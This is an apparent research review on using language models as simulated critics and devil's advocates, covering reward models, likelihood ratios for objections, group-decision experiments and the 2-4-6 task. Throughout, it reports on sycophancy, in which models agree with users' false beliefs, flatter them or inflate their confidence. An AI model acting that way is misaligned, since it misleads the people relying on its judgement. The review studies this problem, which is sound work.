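# Simulated critics and interlocutors as tools for stress-testing research arguments

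## What simulated critics are and what counts as help

A simulated critic is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) asked to object to, question or review an argument. Researchers use simulated critics to find the weak points of a paper, a proof or a grant application before a referee does. This is already normal in some fields. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger reported in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that many colleagues run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes.

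Some indirect evidence suggests that the habit works. Gehrunger and colleagues had a model search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent mathematics papers. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the authors' own AI checks are a likely explanation for the drop. But 1.5% of 137 is only two papers, and Gehrunger also says that models may be worse at spotting errors in newer work because AI wrote some of it.

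Mathematics is an easy case because a valid counterexample settles the matter, but most research arguments have no such test. An undated guide from LSE (the London School of Economics), written with the models of 2024 in mind, offers a prompt that researchers can use to get a hostile review of a draft. It tells the model to act as a panel of four "highly critical" academic reviewers, one each for method, theory, practical impact and prose. Each reviewer must give at least two strengths and at least five criticisms, and must tie every criticism to a quotation or a particular passage. The researcher would therefore get at least twenty criticisms whether the draft was superb or hopeless.

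The guide recommends harsh characters because models tend to please the user, which is a reasonable worry. But a model asked for objections will almost always produce some, and the researcher still has to work out whether they identify real problems.

### Forms of simulated critic

A persona instruction is the part of a prompt that tells the model who to be, as in "You are" prompts. Experimenters also use "persona" for descriptions of the user, as in "I am" prompts, which causes some confusion. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds under one heading.

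The sceptical reviewer in the LSE prompt is probably the most familiar character. A user can also ask for a domain expert, such as a statistician, to look for objections that only a specialist would see. The Transmitter's *Boost your writing with AI personas*, a column for neuroscientists from about 2024, suggests a decision-maker at a funding agency or a scientist from outside the author's discipline. Other users name a real person and ask how that person would reply.

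An adversary has the simpler job of arguing against the view. It is a devil's advocate, a human or simulated critic assigned to oppose a view whatever they believe. Authentic dissent comes from a person who actually holds the opposing view. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so a researcher can watch the cases for and against their argument instead of defending one side.

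A questioner makes few claims of its own and asks the author to supply reasons. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) combined questioning with other roles in one prompt that had models play four parrots: one questions the user's starting points, one rebuts, one offers alternative perspectives and one looks for fallacies. Their test case was a child who wants a new smartphone because all their friends have one. In the version run on Claude 3.7, the fallacy-spotting parrot identified an appeal to popularity and asked what a newer phone would do for the child's education or safety. This is a position paper with sample dialogues, and it did not measure whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

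### Sycophancy and pseudo-dissent

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or yield to the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the user's wording affects how sycophantic a model is.

One source of the problem is training on human approval. Developers show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the language model towards high-scoring ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this process can turn even a mild preference for agreement among the people comparing answers into a large bias in the model's behaviour. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales,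 where β is the strength of the training. If a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, agreeing answers all score one point higher than correcting ones, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, and the model then agrees about 40% of the time.

To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user had stated or hinted at a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

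So the reward favoured correction more often than not, and a liking for flattery is too simple an explanation of what people prefer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three sets of human preference data. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, and slightly negative in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

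Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A researcher whose assistant keeps a profile of them may want to turn the profile off before asking for criticism.

Instructing a model to play a critic can make it agree less without making its criticism any better. The result may be pseudo-dissent, meaning objections that look like criticism but give no information about whether the argument is sound. An objection is diagnostic if a critic is more likely to raise it, or an author more likely to find it convincing, when the argument is flawed than when it is sound.

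Measures of sycophancy do not necessarily distinguish sound criticism from rote objection. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) asked people to read conversations with a chatbot and rate its behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A chatbot scores lower on uncritical agreement when it disagrees with the user's points or questions the user's assumptions, and the scale deliberately makes no reference to who is right. A critic that objected by rote would therefore score low on uncritical agreement.

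### The steps between an objection and a better argument

For a simulated critic to improve an argument, several things have to go right in sequence:

1. The critic raises an objection.
2. The objection is correct.
3. It bears on the conclusion, so that the argument is weaker if the objection stands.
4. The author recognises its worth.
5. The author revises well, and does so without yielding to the false objections that arrived alongside it.

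The Transmitter column has a small real example. Its writer gave ChatGPT one page of an old grant application, which had won funding, and told it to suggest improvements under eight headings. One suggestion was that the proposal might overstate how much experiments on a species of electric fish could reveal about the mammalian cerebellum. The writer thought this a legitimate concern and had often heard a similar complaint from human critics. That objection passed the first four steps. Another was that the page lacked preliminary data. This was a false alarm, a criticism of something that is not a fault, because the data were elsewhere in the application, though the writer granted that the page could have given them more prominence. Some other suggestions did not apply to that type of grant.

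The writer could sort these quickly because they had written the application, won the money and had several years to think about it. An author in the middle of a first draft has none of those advantages. Losses also compound across the five steps: if each step succeeded 80% of the time when the previous one had (an invented figure), all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Good results at the first two steps therefore do not show that the author ends up with a better argument.

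False alarms also take up an author's time, even when the author recognizes them. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, describes seeing a model produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Journals normally require authors to answer every point. An author who is only testing a draft can ignore most of the points, but has to read them first.

### How much an objection is worth

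It is possible to be more exact about the difference between a diagnostic objection and pseudo-dissent. Let F be the event that the argument has a serious flaw, S the event that it is sound, and O the event that the critic objects. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after an objection:

P(F | O) = P(O | F) × P(F) / [P(O | F) × P(F) + P(O | S) × P(S)]

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

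odds of a flaw after the objection = odds before × P(O | F) / P(O | S)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the critic objects to flawed arguments with how often it objects to sound ones. It is the only property of the critic that affects this calculation.

If 30 of 100 drafts have a serious flaw and a critic objects to all 100, an author who hears an objection should still put the chance of a flaw at 30%. The likelihood ratio is 1 because the critic is equally likely to object to flawed and sound drafts. A critic that objects to 80% of flawed drafts and 20% of sound ones would object to 24 of the 30 flawed drafts and 14 of the 70 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw to 24/38, or about 63%. It would stay silent on the other 62 drafts, of which 6 are flawed, so silence lowers the chance to about 10%.

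| Critic | Objects to flawed drafts | Objects to sound drafts | Likelihood ratio of an objection | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always objects | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | (never silent) |
| Harsh | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 36% | 18% |
| Discriminating | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| Lenient | 20% | 2% | 10 | 81% | 26% |

A harsh critic and a discriminating one can object to the same share of flawed drafts, so a study that reports only how many errors a critic caught does not distinguish them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71. The study did not measure false positives, so it gives only the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

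Real models can come close to the critic that always objects. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models thousands of published articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors of method, with an instruction to leave out anything uncertain. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, answered yes for 97% to 100% of articles, depending on the journal. The true share of flawed articles is unknown, but the formula still limits how informative an objection could be. If 30% were flawed and the model objected to 99% of all articles, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw from 30% to at most 30.3%. These were not frontier models, and the other two varied more, from 58% to 95%. Models can also err the other way. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports reviewers that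 missed errors and gave inflated scores, and when such a reviewer raises no objection, that is very weak evidence that the paper is sound.

Much better critics exist. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers, and the best systems caught about 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. For most systems, under 10% of the flags on untouched copies were false. The catch rate should not be divided by this figure, because the figure is a share of flags and the formula uses the chance of an objection to a sound paper. A reviewer that raised a dozen flags per paper, 8% of them false, would average about one false alarm per paper.

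In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) gave four models 200 articles from leading journals. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 100% of reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When each article contained one planted flaw, the models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. It would be a similar mistake to treat the ratio of these rates as a likelihood ratio, because recommending revision and naming a particular flaw are different events. The range of recommendation rates does suggest that a "major revision" verdict from some of these models gives almost no information about the paper.

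The calculation so far uses only the fact that the critic objected. An author can also check the objection, so even a critic that always objects can be useful. Suppose that, after checking all twenty criticisms, the author finds a serious one convincing for 70% of flawed drafts and 30% of sound ones. Finding one convincing then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 50%. But the author has to judge which of the critic's objections are valid. This suits people who already have good judgement about the subject, and they may need the critic least.

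Four reviewers simulated by one model in a single reply are unlikely to be independent, so four complaints from them may be little more evidence of a flaw than one. If two discriminating critics did object independently, the likelihood ratios would multiply and the chance of a flaw would rise to about 87%.

### How weak objections can do harm

An author can answer twenty feeble objections in an afternoon. The argument then feels tested, and the author will probably be more confident in it. That confidence is unjustified if the critic would have raised the same twenty objections to a seriously flawed argument, because answering them is then no evidence that the argument is sound.

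Suppose the author believes they have the discriminating critic, and treats a set of objections that all fail as if the critic had raised none. They will lower their estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to about 10%. If the critic in fact raises weak objections to everything, the estimate should have stayed at 30%, so consulting the critic has made the author underestimate the danger by a factor of three.

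This argument is hypothetical and needs testing on actual authors. It is at least plausible, because experiments have found that chatbots inflated people's confidence in their own hypotheses. A sycophantic critic might make things worse by conceding each point as soon as the author replies.

### What studies measure

Research on simulated critics measures three quite different kinds of outcome, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

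The easiest evidence to collect is satisfaction, meaning whether people liked the criticism, found it useful or preferred it to another review. Li describes a survey of authors at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave submissions both AI and human reviews. The authors preferred the AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human ones, but ranked weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' main faults. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Li reports that the judges were ChatGPT and former editors, and doubts that the editors knew the papers well enough to assess scientific depth. A critic's manner probably affects such ratings too. Rehani and colleagues found that people viewed a chatbot more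 favourably when it seemed excited to talk, although seeming excited has no obvious connection with being right.

Changed behaviour covers what people do after receiving criticism, such as rewriting a section or dropping a claim. It shows that the criticism had some effect, but not that the effect was good, since an author may drop a sound claim under pressure from a false objection. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect ordinary review cycles in a realistic setting.

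Accuracy or quality is the outcome that matters most here, and it is the hardest to measure. The researcher needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on whether the author was pleased. Planted errors and questions with known answers both provide one. For arguments with no known answer, experts can grade the criticisms on a rating scale or compare them with what human reviewers said. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026), which evaluates a tool for authors who have not yet submitted, points out a weakness in the comparison with human reviewers. An objection that none of them raised may be invalid, or it may be a real problem that they all missed.

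## Devil's advocates in groups: people, then language models

People appointed critics long before language models could fill the role. In 1587 the Catholic Church began assigning an official, the original devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional office in 1983, but when it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to make the case against her. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so he was arguing his own view rather than an assigned one.

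Psychologists have compared these two kinds of critic in small-group experiments. A model told to object is in much the same position as the Church's official, so the human results are a reasonable guide to what might go wrong with the model.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

The best-known comparison is by the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues. Nemeth describes two of their experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. As expected from pretesting, every participant favoured a low figure.

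Each participant then read arguments attributed to the other three members, which the researchers had written in advance. Two members always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely for high compensation, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

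Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. An author who gains confidence from answering a chatbot's weak objections may likewise just be finding more support for an existing view.

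The second experiment, published in 2001, tested whether it helps if the advocate believes what she is saying. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed comments from the same script in every condition. In one condition she was an ordinary dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had openly asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with the script, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know what she thought. After the discussion, the participants suggested as many solutions as they could.

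Only the ordinary dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ from each other on any measure. Apparently it made no difference that one of them was known to hold the view sincerely, and so differed from the ordinary dissenter only in having been asked to argue.

Nemeth suggests several reasons. An advocate playing a role does not show the courage of someone who stands alone against a group. The others know that the advocate is acting, even when her words match her beliefs, and there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone playing a part. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth makes a similar point about arguing with someone who is pretending. These are after-the-fact explanations that the experiments did not test separately.

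Another possible reason is that sincere disagreement is evidence. If a colleague has looked at the same case and reached a different conclusion unprompted, that is some reason to think the majority is wrong. An assigned advocate would have objected whatever the merits, so a group can rationally ignore the fact that she objects, though not her arguments. But this cannot fully explain the result. The advocate who was known to believe her script gave the group the same evidence as the ordinary dissenter and still had no effect, so being assigned the role seems to have reduced her influence in itself.

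Neither experiment measured whether the groups got anything right. The compensation case had no correct answer, and Nemeth claims that dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is mistaken. Such stimulation is useful to a researcher who is short of ideas, but it isn't enough for one who wants to know whether an argument is sound.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others two members had disagreed with the third. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers tested whether the groups sought out information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, and it seems to have done so partly by making people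 less confident.

This study had no script, so the real minorities may have had better arguments than the appointed advocates. Nemeth's experiments rule out that explanation, but their discussions were rather artificial. The two designs have different weaknesses but support the same general conclusion, which makes it more believable than either would alone.

Real disagreement can also lead to more correct answers. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four candidates. In a hidden profile, each member holds only part of the information, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when no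 member had favoured the best candidate.

A devil's advocate may still help when a group already has a real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. This tendency fell in groups that both disagreed beforehand and used a devil's advocate.

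### Structured conflict and red teams

Management researchers have judged the devil's advocate more favorably. They usually compare it with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus and with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must offer a counterproposal as well as objections. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested all three on fast-advancing middle managers. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better decisions than consensus did, but the managers accepted those decisions less readily. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a similar trade-off, in which devil's advocacy improved the decisions of teams facing a hidden profile but also increased personal friction.

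*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from the fifty years after the first study of dialectical inquiry. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, whereas the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. This split is hard to interpret because most of the experiments used students without a leader, while the field studies followed practising managers who had one. Organisations that try dialectical inquiry on a real strategy also have no comparison group, so they may overrate it.

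Much of the apparent conflict with Nemeth comes from the choice of comparison. An assigned critic can be worse than a sincere one and still be better than none. Until a colleague has time to read their draft, many researchers are choosing between a simulated critic and no critic, so the comparison in the management studies is more relevant to them.

A red team is a group assigned to criticise or defeat a plan. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie have recommended red teams as a stronger form of devil's advocacy. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, finds some evidence for their value in mock trials and war games, but little general evidence that they improve group decisions. Intelligence agencies also use red teams, but published comparisons of intelligence judgements made with and without them are hard to find. Nemeth doubts that red teams solve the problem, because their members are still playing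 a role.

A red team's success might be better evidence of a flaw than a lone advocate's speech. If a team is asked to break into a computer network and gets in, the network had a flaw, regardless of what the team believed or who told it to try. An advocate can make a speech against a position whether or not it is flawed. The red team's advantage is greatest where something other than persuasion decides who has won, which is rarely the case for a research argument.

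### Four versions of a language-model advocate

A human devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly for a view they do not hold, or worry about what the group will think of them. A language model might avoid both problems. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this using GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

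Groups of two or three people read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw the recommendation of a conventional prediction program, discussed the case by text and made a final prediction. The majority's final prediction became the group's. The researchers had deliberately trained the program on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others, so a group could do well by working out when to overrule it.

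The language model argued either against the program's recommendation or against the majority's initial prediction. In the non-interactive versions it posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed out of the discussion. In the interactive versions it processed each new message in steps:

1. It classified the message as analysis of the case, a question, or neither, and went on only if it was analysis.
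2. It checked whether the writer was on the side that it had to oppose.
3. If so, it challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

The side it attacked depended only on what the program or the majority had said. All four versions therefore closely resemble the critic that always objects, although a particular criticism could still be good.

There were 350 participants in 120 groups, including 24 groups with no advocate.

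| Target of the advocate | Interactive | Accuracy, compared with no advocate | Reliance on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's recommendation | Yes | Higher (p = 0.047) | No significant change |
| Program's recommendation | No | No significant change | Perhaps more reliance on correct advice (p = 0.062) |
| Majority's prediction | Yes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Majority's prediction | No | No significant change | No significant change |

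The evidence that the advocate helped is rather weak. The one significant gain in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations, which would be about 7 percentage points on a case that half of all groups get right (95% interval from almost zero to about 13). Its p-value was 0.047, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four versions. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of case in the program's training data. None of the versions reliably stopped groups from following the program when it was wrong.

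The failure of the versions that opposed the majority is probably more relevant to authors than the success of the version that criticised a program's recommendation. Participants had little invested in that recommendation, but a researcher who asks for objections to their own draft already believes what the critic is attacking, as the majority did. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments may have been too weak to change a majority's mind, or that challenging people's own opinions may have made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed the program.

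The groups with the most accurate version rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups whose advocate criticised the program only at the start. Choosing a version by these ratings would therefore have meant rejecting the most accurate one. These groups also rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than groups with no advocate did. Perhaps the arguing was unpleasant, since they wrote about 200 more words than groups with no advocate.

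Some of the complaints were about the model's limitations. It sometimes repeated an argument or kept asking about facts that were missing from the profile, and participants started to ignore it. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Current models should make these mistakes less often, but a stronger model would still have had the same instructions about which side to attack, so it is unclear how much of the result would change.

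### One junior against three seniors

A group may already contain an authentic dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, set up this situation with 48 people in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could apparently withhold the last quarter of the junior's full payment. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior an ambitious one. Each group made two business decisions by text chat. During one of them, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after about every eight messages.

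People were more satisfied when the model took part. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. The juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose most, from 4.08 to 4.96. But psychological safety, roughly how free people felt to disagree, did not change significantly. The decisions had no correct answer and the study measured outcome quality by the participants' own opinions, so it cannot show whether the decisions got better.

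The follow-up, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), had 96 people in 24 groups. Every group again made one decision without AI. For the other decision, half the groups had a model that posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the model a private message, which the model reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know this was possible. This was meant to let juniors disagree without risk, since nobody could tell their objections from the model's.

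Letting the model relay the juniors' counterarguments backfired. The juniors rated the overall experience 2.92 on average with the relay, compared with 3.79 without AI and 4.92 when the model made only its own counterarguments. Their psychological safety was also lower with the relay than without AI (3.17 versus 4.25), and they felt more marginalised.

Interviews suggest a reason. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors had to watch the group brush aside their opinions, and could not defend them as their own without giving up their anonymity. They also had to wait for the model's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on. The evidence does not quite show that attributing the message to the AI caused the harm, because the study had no condition in which another person relayed the junior's view.

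The final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so the model's own counterarguments made juniors feel better about decisions that mostly went against them. One junior said of the relay that if the outcome is the same, it would be better to decide without the AI.

These papers probably should not count as two independent successes for AI counterarguments, because the larger study seems to include the 12 groups from the smaller one. The juniors' psychological safety with the AI has the same mean (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, and the figures for satisfaction with the outcome also match once the later paper's two ratings are averaged.

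### Facilitators and hidden profiles

A facilitator helps a group use what its members know, and may or may not argue against them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, studied facilitation in a preregistered experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The best city's good points outnumbered its bad ones by 6, and the runner-up's by 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that each member's own information favoured the runner-up.

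Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message that encouraged them to share information. Others had a human facilitator or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds, encouraged quiet members to speak and kept track of pros and cons. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no help.

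This did not lead to better decisions. Among groups with no help, 31% chose the best city, compared with 21% of those with the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. These differences were not significant. The experiment was designed to detect a change in the number of facts shared, so it is less informative about decisions. A rough 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4o runs from 23 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

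The groups had usually heard enough to make a better choice. If those with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad points raised in their discussions, 63% would have chosen the best city. Alsobay and colleagues found that information about the runner-up had a disproportionate influence, perhaps because everyone had initially preferred that city. An author can likewise read a correct objection and give it too little weight.

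A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job in a hidden-profile task. Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached a unanimous correct decision. The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) both when a facilitator posted to the whole group and when each member had a private one.

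The facilitator in this study used GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. After new messages, the model scored how helpful each action would be from 0 to 100, and it acted only if the highest score was above 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right choice. Devil's advocacy scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives. If groups that agree quickly are more often wrong, the objection is at least slight evidence that the group is wrong.

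The devil's advocate's effect is hard to isolate because most participants also received summaries and no condition separated the two. The measure of success may also overstate the facilitator's benefit. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from winning over the last member of a group that already had a correct majority. Alsobay and colleagues counted majority decisions, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

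The experiments also differed in model, group size and timing, and any of these might explain the different results. Another possible explanation is whether the members disagreed at the start. In the city task every member began with information that favoured the same wrong answer, while in the hiring task each member's information favoured a different candidate. This explanation fits the older research well. Human groups found hidden profiles more often when they disagreed at the outset, and a devil's advocate reduced escalation only in groups that disagreed. A simulated critic may help people use a disagreement they already have, and do much less for people who all agree. A lone author usually has no initial disagreement to use. This is speculative, but an experiment that varied the members' starting preferences with the same facilitator could test it.

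People can also like a facilitator that doesn't measurably help them. In two studies reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations among charities. Language model facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study, but participants consistently preferred having one. They gave inclusiveness as their main reason, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

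The facilitators also influenced the outcome, shifting the share that went to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. There is no correct way to divide a donation, so the shift was not necessarily for the worse. But participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where the shift occurred, so they did not seem to become more wary of a facilitator that was influencing them.

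### Can a machine be an authentic dissenter?

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member in an awkward position. But "genuine" does not describe their own advocate's viewpoints well, because it would have argued the opposite case if the program had made the opposite recommendation about the same defendant.

Nemeth's second experiment suggests that this would be a problem even if models had sincere beliefs. The advocate who believed her script was no more stimulating than the others, because someone had asked her to argue. A model told to find fault is at best in her position. It also risks nothing by objecting, whereas a junior who contradicts three seniors is taking a risk, so the others can infer that the junior probably means it. Nemeth also thinks that persistence helps make a dissenter effective, and a sycophantic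 model has little of it. The seniors who ignored the AI may have been reacting to some of this.

Instead of telling a model to object, a user can ask whether an argument is sound without saying which answer they want or whose argument it is. If the model then concludes that the argument fails, nobody assigned it that view. Its disagreement is evidence if it is more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones, whether or not it believes what it says. A critic does not need a stake in the outcome to provide this evidence, and having one can even make the criticism less reliable, as when a rival reviews a paper.

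Nemeth's dissenter used the same words in every condition, so the results also depended on how people responded to the dissenter. How people respond to machines may vary a good deal. Chiang and colleagues noticed that participants often treated the advocate as a person and answered it emotionally. People might also take a machine's disagreement more seriously if they had seen it be right before, but participants had little chance to see that in a single short session.

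Some benefits of dissent may not depend on the dissenter being sincere. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. One junior participant in the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues described a similar effect when the AI also dissented: "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." This helps a group with a silent minority, but it is less obviously useful to someone working alone, such as the participants in experiments on how chatbots affect individual rule discovery. Adding more simulated critics is not a reliable substitute for a real minority, because panels of simulated agents tend to agree too readily.

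A model can probably provide the evidence that comes with authentic dissent if nobody has told it which side to take. It is much less clear whether it can make people think as hard as a sincere human opponent does. None of these experiments gave people the same objections from a model under two descriptions, as criticism somebody had requested and as the model's own conclusion. That experiment would be fairly cheap, and it would show whether Nemeth's distinction applies to machines.

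## Chatbots that agree, contradict or ignore your hypothesis

Several of the group experiments had no right answer, and in all of them people could influence each other as well as respond to the model. A number game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960 avoids both problems. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that Wason showed 29 people the sequence 2-4-6, told them it obeyed a hidden rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers must increase. Six people identified it correctly the first time they announced an answer, and 21 eventually did.

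People usually start with a guess that is narrower than the true rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and test it on sequences that fit, such as 8-10-12. The experimenter confirms that 8-10-12 obeys the rule, which makes the guess look better. But 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the true rule, so it can't show which is right. Testing 1-2-3 would have refuted the guess immediately, because that sequence obeys the true rule but doesn't fit the guess.

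A researcher who asks a chatbot for evidence about an idea is in a slightly different position, because the chatbot picks the examples.

### Five chatbots and one hidden rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot supply the sequences in the game and changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even". The 557 participants, recruited online, first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then presented two more sequences, and participants gave a new guess and rating after each. The study used five versions of the chatbot.

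| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess while obeying the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but orders to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
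| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% |

Of the 504 people who gave a final guess, about 69 found the rule, ranging from roughly 28 with the random chatbot to 6 with the default one. The rates differed overall by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001), but the individual comparisons are less clear. The disconfirming and confirming chatbots, which provide the most direct test of whether contradiction beats agreement, did not differ significantly (p = 0.143). The disconfirming chatbot did beat the default one (p = 0.043), but only on a one-sided test, and the two-sided 95% interval just includes zero. The evidence for a gap between the random and default chatbots is much stronger (23.6 percentage points, interval 13 to 34), although this comparison was exploratory.

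Batista and Griffiths do not report a test comparing the random and disconfirming conditions, the comparison that matters most for simulated critics. A rough calculation from their percentages gives a difference of 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 27. The advantage of independence over contradiction is probably real, but it would be good to see it in an experiment where researchers predicted it in advance.

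They also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. This claim is weaker than it sounds because they treated any difference in discovery of less than 11.9 points as negligible, and that margin is larger than either chatbot's discovery rate.

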